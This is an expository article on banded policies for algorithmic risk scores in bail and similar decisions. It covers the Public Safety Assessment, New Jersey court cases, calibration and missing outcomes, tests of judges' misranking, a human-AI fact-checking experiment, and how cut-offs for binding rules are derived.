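# Banded Authority for Algorithmic Risk Scores: Binding Rules at the Extremes, Human Discretion in Between

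## Risk scores, bands and the range from advice to command

Courts, parole boards, child-protection agencies, immigration authorities and hospitals use risk scores when making decisions about people. A risk score is a number computed from data about a person that estimates how likely a stated outcome is, such as a defendant missing a court date. Most agencies give the score to an official as advice. In some, a very low or very high score determines the decision, and a judge, caseworker or clinician decides the cases in between.

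A banded policy divides the risk scale into bands, ranges of scores that the policy treats alike. A cut-off is the score at which one band ends and the next begins. In a binding band, the score determines the action, either always or unless someone overrides it. In the middle band, a human decides freely, with or without seeing the score.

Bail in the United States is a good example because several courts publish both their scoring rules and their rules for acting on the scores. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person may go home until trial, and on what conditions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the usual hearing, in which the judge weighs the risk that the person will not return to court and the risk of a new crime, along with other concerns. Because the person has not been found guilty,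 the consensus is that only a substantial risk justifies jail. In many places the judge can also set cash bail, which is money the defendant must deposit to be released.

### One defendant, from record to ruling

Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool built with money from the foundation Arnold Ventures. Its nine factors cover the person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or sex. Staff enter the facts, and software adds up the points to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest, along with a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that supports the tool, publishes the points in its guide *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

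In July 2017, police in Camden, New Jersey, charged Jonathan Mercedes with shooting another driver after a quarrel on the road. When they arrested him three weeks later, they reported finding heroin in his car, which led to a second set of charges. Pretrial staff calculated a separate risk score for each set. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), his record included felony-level drug convictions, lesser convictions and one conviction for simple assault. He had missed court once in the past two years and eight times before that.

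On the failure-to-appear scale, a prior conviction adds one point, a single recent missed court date adds two, and older missed dates add a single point no matter how many there are. Mercedes had four points, which convert to a score of 4. On the new-arrest scale, he had one point each for a misdemeanor conviction, a felony conviction, a violent conviction and the recent missed date. His score of 4 on that scale implies two more points, almost certainly for a past sentence to incarceration. The shooting charge and his earlier convictions also brought him to the four points that trigger the violence flag.

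For the heroin case, the only new fact staff recorded was that he already had a charge pending. A pending charge is worth one point on the first scale and three on the second, so his scores rose to 5 and 6. The flag disappeared because a drug charge is not a violent one.

The trial judge concluded that the shooting case did not count as a "pending charge", and the Supreme Court agreed. If the pending-charge answer is removed, both scores fall back to 4. One such wrong entry can move a person across two bands under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), the state's current rules for acting on the scores. On the drug charges alone, a 6 on either scale leads to "No Release Recommended", while a pair of 4s leads to release with one phone call and one meeting a month.

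The trial judge declined to detain Mercedes. The Supreme Court sent the case back and kept him in custody meanwhile, in part because the judge seemed to have given little weight to his eight missed court dates, which the justices considered a "troublesome pattern". The PSA counts eight old absences the same as one.

### The same score, different policies

The court heard a second appeal alongside that one. Hassan Travis had no convictions and no missed court dates, and he scored 1 on both scales, the lowest possible. Staff still recommended against releasing him because the charge was first-degree robbery. New Jersey's framework screens for certain charges before it uses the scores, and some of those charges lead directly to a recommendation against release, regardless of the scores.

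People often confuse the PSA with the local policy that accompanies it. The PSA makes a prediction, and the policy, which New Jersey calls a decision-making framework and other places call a release conditions matrix, attaches actions to that prediction. The scoring is the same everywhere, but policies vary. In New Jersey, the violence flag combined with a violent current charge leads to a recommendation against release. Arizona Courts attach "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended" to the same flag, and the City of New Orleans moves the person up one risk level.

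Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* excludes detention from the matrix, on the ground that a judge should decide it under state law after a hearing. It also excludes cash bail. The same organisation's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against automatic increases for serious charges, but New Jersey has two such increases. Someone who knows only that a county "uses the PSA" therefore does not know much about what happens to people there.

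The PSA estimates what a person will do if released, but Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that this does not show what an intervention would change. They sort defendants into four groups. Some would avoid a new arrest with or without cash bail, and some would be rearrested either way. Cash bail would prevent a new arrest for a third group and cause one for the fourth. Two people with a score of 5 may belong to different groups, and the score does not distinguish them. Anyone who attaches an action to a band therefore needs separate evidence about that action's effects.

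### Five levels of authority

A policy can give a score anything from no force to complete force. In rising order:

1. Score shown. The official sees an advisory score, one that they may consult and may ignore without giving reasons.
2. Recommendation. The score comes with a suggested action, which the official may also ignore.
3. Default. The action takes effect unless a human actively changes it.
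4. Presumption. The official must take the action unless they state reasons for departing from it.
5. Mandate. The action follows from the score and the official may not change it.

An override is a human decision that departs from the action attached to a band. Defaults, presumptions and mandates all make a band binding, but only a mandate rules out overrides.

Recommendations can be weak, changing some decisions but leaving most as they were. In a randomised trial in four Utah counties, which Imai, Shin and colleagues analyse, judges saw the PSA and its recommendation in some cases and not in others. Where the tool favoured release without cash bail, judges set cash bail about 72 percent of the time when they had seen the recommendation and about 80 percent of the time when they had not. (Both figures are calculated from the trial's published shares of all cases.)

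Names are a poor guide to the level of authority. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research calls its release conditions "presumptive" but means only that they are a starting point, so they count as recommendations on the list above. New Jersey's "recommendations" carry more force, because a judge who departs from one must explain why. Their force varies, though, because state law generally presumes release. In the Mercedes ruling, the state's Supreme Court held that, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence, a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself.

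A mandate can also bind someone who does not decide the outcome. New Jersey's legislature requires pretrial staff to recommend against release for certain gun charges, but the judge is free to reject that recommendation and may detain the defendant only if the prosecutor asks. The New Jersey Judiciary counted 146 such charges in the year to June 2025 on which detention was legally possible, and judges detained the defendants in about half of them. The Judiciary does not know how often prosecutors had asked for detention. To judge how binding a policy is, it is useful to ask what the person with the final say must do to depart from it.

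Different bands can have different levels. The policies below are invented, to show the range.

| Policy | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice throughout | Score shown | Score shown | Score shown |
| Binds at the low end | Presumption of release | Judge decides | Judge decides, with a recommendation |
| Binds at the high end | Judge decides | Judge decides | Mandate: no release |
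| Binds at both ends | Mandate: release | Judge decides without seeing the score | Default: detention hearing |

Real policies do not always fit the columns. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* describes Kentucky's presumption of release, which covers moderate scores as well as low ones. Louisiana bars prisoners who score above low risk from parole, so its mandate covers middle scores too. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a top score on a call to the child-protection hotline triggers an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it.

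### Calibration, false positives and missing outcomes

A score is calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk have the outcome. PSA scores come without percentages, so each jurisdiction has to find out what risk a 1 or a 6 represents there. About 90 percent of people who scored 1 succeeded on release in the places where researchers developed the tool, but a court that has just adopted it cannot assume the same rate.

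Among defendants whom New Jersey judges released in 2021, 2022 and 2023, an average of just under 12 percent of those with a new-arrest score of 1 were charged again before their case ended or the tracking period closed. Among those with a score of 6, the average was a little over 61 percent. The judiciary cites this rise as a sign that the tool is working properly. The rise shows that the scores rank people in the right order, but calibration is a stricter property, and testing it requires a predicted percentage to compare with the result. The rates also change over time. For a score of 6, New Jersey Courts report 58.7 percent in 2022 and 66.2 percent in 2023.

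Those figures show roughly how many false positives a binding high band would produce, meaning people treated as high risk who would not have had the outcome. Had New Jersey jailed everyone with a 6 whom it released, nearly 39 in every 100 would have been false positives. The share is higher for the violence flag, because violence is rarer. About 17 percent of flagged defendants were charged with a new violent offence, so jailing all of them would have meant some 83 false positives in every 100. Risk labels obscure these error rates. The federal courts' tool has five risk levels, and according to The Appeal fewer than 20 percent of people at the highest one face a new charge.

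Predictions based on extreme scores can still be wrong often. In New Jersey, predicting that someone with a score of 1 will get no new charge is wrong about one time in eight, and predicting that someone with a 6 will get one is wrong more than one time in three. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, propose setting the bands by error rate instead. The algorithm would attach an expected error to each prediction and leave the case to the judge whenever that error was too large. In New Jersey, such a rule would probably be binding in many cases at the bottom of the scale and few at the top.

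All of these rates are limited to people whom judges released, because nobody sees what a detained person would have done if released. This is the missing-outcome problem, which researchers also call "selective labels". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a person in jail cannot, by definition, fail to appear for trial, and has little chance to commit another crime. Data on detained people therefore lack the outcome that the score is meant to predict.

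The gap matters in practice. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, worked with 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases. Only 0.01 percent of the cases in which a judge had denied bail ended in a failure to appear, typically because of something like an escape or a death. They tried five ways of dealing with defendants whose detention hid the outcome:

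- take the recorded appearances at face value
- assume that every one of them would have fled
- drop them from the data
- drop them, and give more weight to the released defendants who most resemble them
- copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants

Changing the method changed the predictions, sometimes more than changing the type of model did. Each method rests on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data.

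*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues that released defendants are plausibly safer than detained ones, since judges hold back those who look most dangerous. If so, the true rate for everyone with a 6 is above 61 percent, and the share of false positives is smaller than the count suggests. But the paper also raises a problem for supporters of the tools. If detained people really are far more dangerous, judges were already finding them without an algorithm. There is also little reason to trust a tool on detained defendants, whose outcomes cannot be observed, if it cannot beat judges on released ones.

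Under a banded policy, mistakes are easier to detect in the low band than in the high one. If an agency releases everyone below a low cut-off, it sees the outcomes within a year or so and can correct a cut-off that it set too high. But it can't learn what people above a high cut-off would have done if it detains them all. A mistaken rule there would look exactly like a successful one, since nobody in that band would commit the predicted crime.

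### Rules and discretion

Consistency is the degree to which similar people get the same decision regardless of who decides. A rule makes decisions more consistent because two defendants with the same score get the same action from a lenient judge and from a severe one, but that action can't reflect anything the score leaves out. Discretion lets judges use private information, meaning what the human can see about a case and the algorithm cannot, though two judges may treat the same defendant differently.

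The amount of private information a judge has depends on the procedure. In Imai, Jiang and colleagues' trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge had a police officer's sworn account and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and years in the area. The Utah judges decided from a file, without a hearing or lawyers. A binding rule would sacrifice less in Utah because the judge there has less to add.

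A policy also cannot avoid the choice by allowing exceptions freely. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, an agency of the US Department of Justice, a matrix sets out what a jurisdiction wants in "the run-of-the-mill case". Any real caseload also includes unusual cases, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research warns that jurisdictions should limit the situations that justify a departure, or the exceptions may overshadow the rule and decisions may become inconsistent again.

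Travis is a hard case despite his low scores. A rule that released everyone with two scores of 1 would have released him. The trial judge, who detained him, knew that the robbery involved gunfire, that fingerprints on the victim's car matched his and that the victim had picked out his photograph. The judge also knew that he had a job and had turned himself in. A legislature can write the charge into the rule, as New Jersey in effect has, but it cannot write in evidence specific to one case, such as the fingerprints. Banded authority rests on the claim that such facts seldom change the right decision at the ends of the scale but often do in the middle. That claim needs separate evidence for each band.

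## Choosing which cases to bind

A rule works better than a person's discretion when the person's mistakes, and any aims they do not share with the public, do more harm than their private information does good. A judge may learn in court that a defendant has just lost his home, which helps to predict whether he will come back. The same judge may read too much into the defendant's manner, or detain people more readily than the law intends. A binding band removes both the judge's knowledge and the judge's errors, so whether to bind depends on which matters more at the scores in that band.

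### What theory predicts at the extremes

Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, works out this balance for a firm that hires many people at once. The firm sees each applicant's test result. A manager interviews the applicants and learns things the test does not show, but she also favours some of them for reasons that do not matter to the firm. The firm loses good candidates who test badly if it hires strictly by test result, but if it lets the manager choose, her biases affect who is hired. When those biases are strong enough, the firm would do better with the test alone.

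The same restriction suits a biased manager and a mistaken one, because a manager who cares too much about interview skills makes the same choices as one who overrates the evidence from her own interviews.

In Frankel's model, the firm does best by fixing the share of applicants the manager may accept at each test result and letting her pick the individuals. If ability, errors and biases all follow bell curves, the best shares form an S-curve:

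share accepted = Φ(γT − c)

Here T is the test result and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The constant c controls the total number of people the firm accepts. γ is the steepness of the curve, and a steeper curve leaves the manager less discretion. The best γ is higher when her biases are stronger and lower when her private information is better.

The formula also works for bail, with release in place of hiring. The table applies it to two invented judges who must each release 72 percent of defendants, the share released in the New York City data described below. For both judges, the hearing is as informative as the score. One judge has no bias, while the other's biases vary from defendant to defendant as much as the defendants' true risks do. The scores are in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of defendants fall within one standard deviation of the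 average.

| Defendant's score | Best share to release, unbiased judge | Best share to release, strongly biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation safer than average | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| Average | 88% | 99.7% |
| Half a standard deviation riskier | 62% | 67% |
| One standard deviation riskier | 29% | 3% |
| Two standard deviations riskier | 1% | Almost 0% |

In the model, a hearing can shift the estimate of a defendant's risk by about the same amount whatever their score. If the score is far from the point at which the judge would detain, that shift rarely changes the decision. This is the case even for the unbiased judge when a defendant is one standard deviation safer than average, or two riskier. For the biased judge, discretion is worth keeping only in a narrow range of scores.

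A court that releases most defendants could justify a much wider binding band at the low end than at the high end. When most defendants should be released, release becomes nearly automatic not far from the average score, while detention becomes nearly automatic only for the riskiest 2 percent or so, at least for the unbiased judge.

All of this assumes that the judge's private information is equally informative at every score, which may be false. For example, Hassan Travis had the lowest possible scores in New Jersey, but what the judge knew about the robbery was unusually informative. Frankel's rule also gives the judge more discretion than a mandate does. Among defendants two standard deviations above average risk, it would let the unbiased judge choose 1 in 100 to release, while a mandate would require detaining them all.

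An agency seldom knows how biased or well informed each of its officials is. Frankel shows that, under certain conditions, a firm in the same position can set one limit for all its managers. The firm sets a minimum steepness, and managers may follow the test more closely if they want to.

### Misranked defendants in New York City

It is hard to tell whether real judges make serious errors at the extremes. A judge who jails someone with a low score may have made a mistake, or she may know something the score leaves out or consider missed court dates especially harmful. Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) develops a test for mistakes that allows for both of these other explanations.

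Suppose a judge releases everyone whose risk of missing court she puts below some limit and detains the rest. If her estimates are right on average, any group she released should miss court at a rate no higher than the limit, and any group she detained would have missed court at a rate no lower than it. This holds wherever she sets the limit and whatever private information she has. So if the high-scoring people she released missed court more often than the low-scoring people she detained would have, she has ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

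Rambachan deals with the missing outcomes of detained people by using New York's near-random assignment of bail judges. Judges rotate through shifts, so those who sit in the same courtroom at similar times get similar defendants. The lenient judges release more people, which reveals more outcomes.

An invented example shows how this helps. Out of 100 low-scoring defendants, the lenient judges release 96, of whom 4 miss court. Even if all 4 people they detained would also have missed court, the total would be 8. A stricter judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 80, of whom 3 miss court. At most 5 of the 20 she detained, or 25 percent, would therefore have missed court. If 35 percent of the high-scoring people she released missed court, she misranked the two groups, because those she released were riskier than the low-scoring people she detained.

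Rambachan's October 2022 draft covers 569,256 cases that followed arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, and it tests the 25 busiest judges, each of whom heard at least 5,000 of these cases. A machine-learning model learned to predict missed court dates from data on defendants whom other judges had released. Rambachan used it to sort each judge's defendants into deciles, or tenths of the risk scale. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who did not, the model rated the first as riskier only about 69 percent of the time. For each judge, Rambachan then compared the people released from the riskier five deciles with the people detained from the safer five.

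At least 20 percent of the 25 judges failed, even though the test let each judge apply different limits to defendants of different races and ages. When the limits could vary by race and by whether the charge was a felony, 32 percent failed. Both figures are corrected for running many tests at once. Without that correction, about half the judges failed. The true share could be even higher, because the method makes worst-case assumptions about detained defendants.

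Before that correction, the largest misranking for every judge who failed involved defendants in deciles 1–2 or 9–10. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) also found that every judge passed when tested on only the middle deciles. Where the data were clear enough to tell, the judges who failed had reacted too little to the record, treating defendants in the top and bottom deciles as more alike than they were.

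This fits the theory, but the test probably explains part of the pattern. It is easiest to prove that a judge has ranked two groups wrongly when their risks are far apart. In the middle deciles the risks are close together, so a judge could make many errors there without failing the test. The study is therefore good evidence that some judges make mistakes at the extremes, but much weaker evidence that they do well in between.

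In an earlier study of New York City, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found that judges released nearly half of the defendants whom an algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and that more than half of those released then missed court. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions, and concluded that judges treat uninformative details as informative. However, their analysis pooled the judges, and Rambachan points out that it had to assume all of them shared the same aims and the same private information, an assumption the later test drops.

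Neither study shows that a court should detain everyone at the top. A judge who releases riskier defendants while detaining safer ones has misranked them, but that doesn't show which decision was wrong. If she detained some of the risky defendants she now releases and released the same number of safe ones she now detains, the result would be better however one weighs missed court dates against needless detentions. But binding only one end changes how many people go to jail, and whether that is an improvement does depend on that weighing. Even in the riskiest 1 percent, roughly four in ten of the people judges released came to court.

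### Automating the extremes or everything

Rambachan then simulated having an algorithm decide in place of the judges who had failed. He measured welfare by a weighted count of two errors, releasing someone who misses court and detaining someone who would have appeared, and tried many different weightings. Because the outcomes of detained people are uncertain, he compared the worst case under the algorithm with the worst case under the judge.

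In one version, the algorithm decided only the cases in deciles 1–2 and 9–10, and the judge decided the rest. This never did worse than the judge alone under any weighting, and under some it raised worst-case welfare by up to 20 percent. In the other, the algorithm decided every case, which usually helped too but reduced worst-case welfare by up to 25 percent under some weightings.

Full automation failed to help, or did harm, when a needless detention counted as between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date. At those weightings, the algorithm released about as many people as the judges did. When the policymaker and the judge roughly agree on how many people to release, an algorithm can help mainly by choosing better which people to release, and in the middle deciles the judge's private information seems to have been worth more than the algorithm's consistency. At other weightings,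 part of the gain from full automation probably came from replacing a judge who was stricter or more lenient than the policymaker wanted. A policymaker could fix that problem without an algorithm, for example by changing the legal standard for detention.

The simulation automated the extremes only for judges who had failed the test, but a statute would bind every judge. For someone designing a banded policy, this is the biggest gap in the evidence. For the judges who passed, Rambachan reports only the effect of full automation, which could make outcomes worse. He also chose which deciles to automate after finding the mistakes there, in the same cases, so another court should expect a smaller gain. The simulation also assumes that the algorithm's decision is final. Rambachan and Ludwig call their version of the simulation a thought exercise and write that such tools should assist judges, not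 replace them.

Several objections apply to the finding of misranking itself:

- **Other aims.** The main test considers only missed court dates, which were the only risk New York asked its judges to weigh. A judge who privately worried about new crimes could look mistaken when she was not. But Rambachan and Ludwig got similar results when they counted rearrests. At least 64 percent of judges failed when the outcome was either a missed court date or a rearrest, and at least 20 percent failed when missed dates, non-violent rearrests and violent rearrests were three separate concerns.
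- **Unrecorded reasons.** A judge might be more lenient towards defendants with families to support, and the data do not record who they are. If such defendants were also more likely to miss court, the test could mistake mercy for a bad prediction.
- **Random assignment.** Statistical checks supported it overall but not for young Black defendants, although the differences were small. Most of the largest misrankings involved Black defendants, so this weakness affects the central result.
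- **Age.** The cases are from 2008 to 2013, and in 2019 New York substantially changed the conditions under which judges can set bail.

None of these seems strong enough to account for the result, though the second can't be tested with the same records. Together, they give a court good reason to check its own judges before copying New York's deciles.

### An experiment with known answers

Researchers can avoid missing outcomes by studying a task where they know every correct answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). They used 41,969 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65 percent of them true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers then calibrated these probabilities.

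In July 2024, 1,501 American adults recruited online judged whether each of 30 statements was true. They saw the AI's probability that the statement was true, could look things up, and earned 35 cents for every correct answer plus a chance at a further $20. The researchers used the results to estimate a single curve, V(x), the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing an AI probability of x. They compared V(x) with the accuracy of following the AI. When the AI's probability was 81 percent, a rule that marked the statement true would be right 81 percent of the time, while people who saw that probability were right about 79 percent of the time.

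By this comparison, a score should be binding wherever people who can see it do worse than the score alone. In the experiment, that happened when the AI's probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69. Between those values, people did better. When the AI's probability was 0.50, no better than chance, they were right 62 percent of the time. The overall averages don't show this pattern, because across all statements people with the AI's help scored 73.5 percent and the AI alone scored 73.3.

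The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the policy that produced it. The researchers therefore tried five policies in September 2024 on a new group, who made 80,000 assessments. The table shows four of those policies, with the AI alone for comparison.

| Policy | Accuracy predicted from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
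| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | Not a policy in the trial |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

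The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points. Binding at both ends was the best policy, and showing the probability to people in the middle band made almost no difference. The gains were modest. Binding the ends added 2.6 points to what people achieved with the AI's help, and keeping people in the middle added 1.6 points to what the AI would have achieved alone.

People did worse at the extremes mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements that participants marked as certainly false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to give the AI's probability its proper weight would have added only 0.1. Participants also tried less hard when the AI was confident, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when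 it gave a probability of 50 percent, but this had little effect on accuracy.

The right bands also depend on how accurate the score is. Using the same curve, Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026 that could search the web. The share of statements left to people fell from about 45 percent to 14 percent, and the predicted benefit of involving them fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. Both fell because the better model's assessments were seldom uncertain, not because people had become worse at the task. When an agency adopts a more accurate risk score, its middle band should also shrink, provided the new score moves cases out of the uncertain range.

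### From fact-checking to jail

The criterion carries over to decisions about liberty much better than the experiment's cut-offs do. If those cut-offs applied to New Jersey's new-arrest scores, the lowest score would be binding, because only about 12 percent of released defendants with that score faced a new charge. The highest score would not be binding, because its rate was a little over 61 percent, within the range where people did better than the AI.

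The violence flag shows why nobody should borrow the cut-offs directly. Only about 17 percent of the flagged defendants whom judges released faced a new violent charge, so a rule that only maximised accuracy would release everyone with the flag, without a judge's involvement. Hardly any legislature would accept that, because a violent crime and a needless detention are not equally harmful. The method can handle this if the designer minimises a weighted total of the errors instead of maximising accuracy. Somebody then has to decide how much weight each kind of error gets, a choice that the designer of a fact-checking contest can avoid.

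The participants also differed from officials. They were amateurs assessing politically neutral statements, and they shared the researchers' aims, except that they preferred less effort. Officials may have other aims, which on Frankel's account strengthens the case for a rule, but their professional experience could weaken it. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of radiologists, who judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight. Both groups underused the AI, so a rule might help either, though for different reasons. Neither study provides much evidence about judges who have heard thousands of bail cases but seldom learn how the defendants they detained would have behaved if released.

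Private information also varies more from court to court than it did in the experiment, where everyone had the same search engine. Judges who decide from a file, as in Utah, would probably have a lower V(x), so a rule would outperform them over a wider range of scores. Two counties with the same tool and similar defendants could therefore be right to bind different bands. A county that improves its hearings should reconsider its bands.

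Unlike a fact-checker, who can't change whether a statement is true, a court can also change what happens. For example, a text message may bring to court someone who would otherwise have missed the date. So if jail and unconditional release are the only options at a high score, the right option may be missing under both a binding rule and a judge's discretion.

Finally, estimating V(x) requires knowing whether each decision was correct. At low scores, an agency can come close to knowing this even before it imposes a binding rule, because most of these people are already released, and outcomes among those released by lenient judges show what would happen to most of the rest. At high scores, even lenient judges may detain so many people that the bounds on the missing outcomes are too wide to be useful. It was possible to learn something about New York's riskiest defendants only because judges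 kept releasing them.

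## Setting the cut-offs

An agency that wants binding rules at both ends of the scale needs two cut-offs: the risk below which release is automatic and the risk above which detention is automatic. Both depend on how bad a wrongful release and a wrongful detention are, how much harm the human's own mistakes do, and what human review costs.

### Deriving the two cut-offs

Let r be the probability that a person will fail if released, where failing means having the outcome the score predicts, such as a missed court date. R is the loss from releasing someone who fails, and D is the loss from detaining someone who would not have failed. Releasing someone who does not fail causes no loss. Assume for now that detaining someone who would have failed causes no loss either.

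A rule that releases everyone with risk r has an expected loss of rR per person, and a rule that detains them all has an expected loss of (1 − r)D. The two losses are equal at the break-even risk, r = D/(R + D). Release is better below that risk and detention is better above it. The better rule's expected loss is highest at the break-even risk.

Now let H be the human's expected loss on people with the same score, and k the cost of the review itself, such as court time and the days a person waits in jail for a hearing. The score should bind wherever

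smaller of rR and (1 − r)D < H + k

which means releasing automatically below r = (H + k)/R and detaining automatically above r = 1 − (H + k)/D.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that R and D are both 1, that a judge's expected loss is 0.20 at every score, and that a review adds 0.02 to that loss. The score should then bind below 0.22 and above 0.78. For someone with a 10 percent risk, automatic release has an expected loss of 0.10, which is less than the 0.22 for a judge's review. For someone with a 40 percent risk, the expected loss is 0.40 for automatic release and 0.60 for automatic detention, both more than 0.22, so the judge should decide.

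Chow proposed a rule of this kind in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it in terms of c, the cost of handing a case over. The classifier predicts yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, predicts no if it is below c, and hands over the cases in between. The rule does not require exact probabilities. If the upper cut-off is 0.80, a person at 0.88 and a person at 0.96 get the same action. Errors in a risk score therefore matter much more near the cut-offs than far from them.

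If both kinds of error count equally and there is no charge for review, H is one minus the human's accuracy, and the rule reduces to the comparison in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives the same rule for "learning to defer", the study of when an algorithm should hand a case to a human.

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test first. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer split a single treatment threshold into two. The doctor rules out the disease without testing below the lower threshold and treats without testing above the upper one. A test, like a bail hearing, is worthwhile only between the two thresholds, where its result could change the decision.

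### When the riskiest group has a 30 percent risk

Suppose the riskiest group a tool can identify has a risk of 30 percent. With the invented costs above, people below 22 percent go home automatically and a judge decides everyone else's case. Nobody is detained automatically, because no group's risk reaches 78 percent.

If the county still made detention mandatory for a top group of 500 people, it would jail 350 who would not have failed in order to stop 150 who would, a loss of 350. Releasing all 500 would result in a loss of 150. Sending them to the judge would result in a loss of 110, with 100 from her mistakes and 10 from the reviews. Mandatory detention is the worst of the three options, even though these are the riskiest people the county sees.

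The bands depend on the costs. The table assumes that the judge wrongly releases a share e of the people who would fail and wrongly detains the same share of those who would not. In the example above, e is 20 percent. The cut-off is then (eD + k)/((1 − e)R + eD) for release and ((1 − e)D − k)/((1 − e)D + eR) for detention. Each row after the first changes one input from the first row, and all the inputs are invented.

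| Case | Release automatically below | Detain automatically above | People with a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = D = 1, judge errs 20% of the time, review costs 0.02 | 22% | 78% | Judge decides |
| Judge errs 10% of the time | 12% | 88% | Judge decides |
| Judge errs 35% of the time | 37% | 63% | Automatic release |
| Review costs 0.12 | 32% | 68% | Automatic release |
| Needless detention is 3 times as bad as a failure | 44% | 92% | Automatic release |
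| Failure is 3 times as bad as a needless detention | 8% | 56% | Judge decides |
| Failure is 10 times as bad as a needless detention | 3% | 28% | Automatic detention |

Both binding bands widen if the judge is less accurate or review is more expensive. Changing how bad a failure is considered relative to a needless detention moves both cut-offs in the same direction. For the 30 percent group, automatic detention becomes the best choice only when a failure counts as more than nine times as bad as a needless detention. Even then, 350 of the 500 people in jail would not have failed. The automatic detention band in the table is probably too wide, because a judge who knew that failures were considered so bad would detain more readily and do better than the table's figures suggest.

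The assumption that detaining someone who would have failed causes no loss also favours detention. Such a person can still lose a job or a home while in jail, and the county still pays for the bed. If every detention counted as a loss of 1 and a failure also counted as 1, release would be better than detention at any risk below 100 percent.

The derivation also assumes that the intervention works. Jail prevents a missed court date almost by definition, but cash bail or supervision may not. If supervision prevents one failure in three (another invented number), it reduces the expected loss by 0.10R per person in a group with a 30 percent risk, and it is worth imposing only if the loss it causes is smaller than that. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that assigns a value to each possible decision for each of the four groups into which they sort defendants. An ordinary risk score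 is a special case of the triage score.

Finally, a policy that gives each case to either the algorithm or the human can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the algorithm has one fact and the expert has another. Each is right half the time, and no way of dividing the cases between them can improve on that. Someone with both facts would always be right. If judges in the middle band can combine the score with what they know, H is lower and the binding bands should be narrower.

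### Extreme ranks and confident predictions

A high rank is not the same as a high probability. Every caseload has a riskiest tenth, even one in which hardly anyone fails.

In Kentucky data that Faddoul and colleagues reanalysed, 32 percent of released defendants with the top failure-to-appear score missed court, and 26 percent of those with the top new-arrest score were arrested again. At the top of the violence scale, 4 percent were arrested for a new violent crime. *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Slobogin 2023) cites a New Mexico study which found that if the state had detained only people with a score of 6, 71 percent of them would have been false positives, almost the same share as in the invented group of 500. In New Jersey, by contrast, a little over 61 percent of released defendants with a new-arrest score of 6 faced a new charge. States count new arrests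 differently, but a law that binds "everyone with a 6" sets a different probability cut-off in each state.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* shows why even the top scores often carry a low probability when the outcome is rare. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the share of future offenders who get the flag divided by the share of everyone else who gets it. It links the odds before and after the flag:

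odds for a flagged person = odds for the whole caseload × likelihood ratio

If 3 percent of defendants will be arrested for a violent felony, the odds are 3 to 97. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 12 to 97, a probability of about 11 percent. A court would have to detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence. The flag would need a ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, but current tools have ratios between 2 and 6, according to published evidence.

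Recalibration rescales a score so that its percentages match the observed rates. It cannot solve this problem, because everyone stays in the same order and a cut-off at the same place in that order selects the same people. But it does make the problem visible, since a judge or legislator would see "11 percent" instead of "high risk".

Even a well-calibrated percentage can depend on arbitrary choices made when building the model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. The researchers used records of past releases to build 78 alternative scoring models with nearly the same accuracy, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91 percent of the time, but for about 30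 percent of people, at least one model disagreed with the rest. Most of these people were close to the cut-off.

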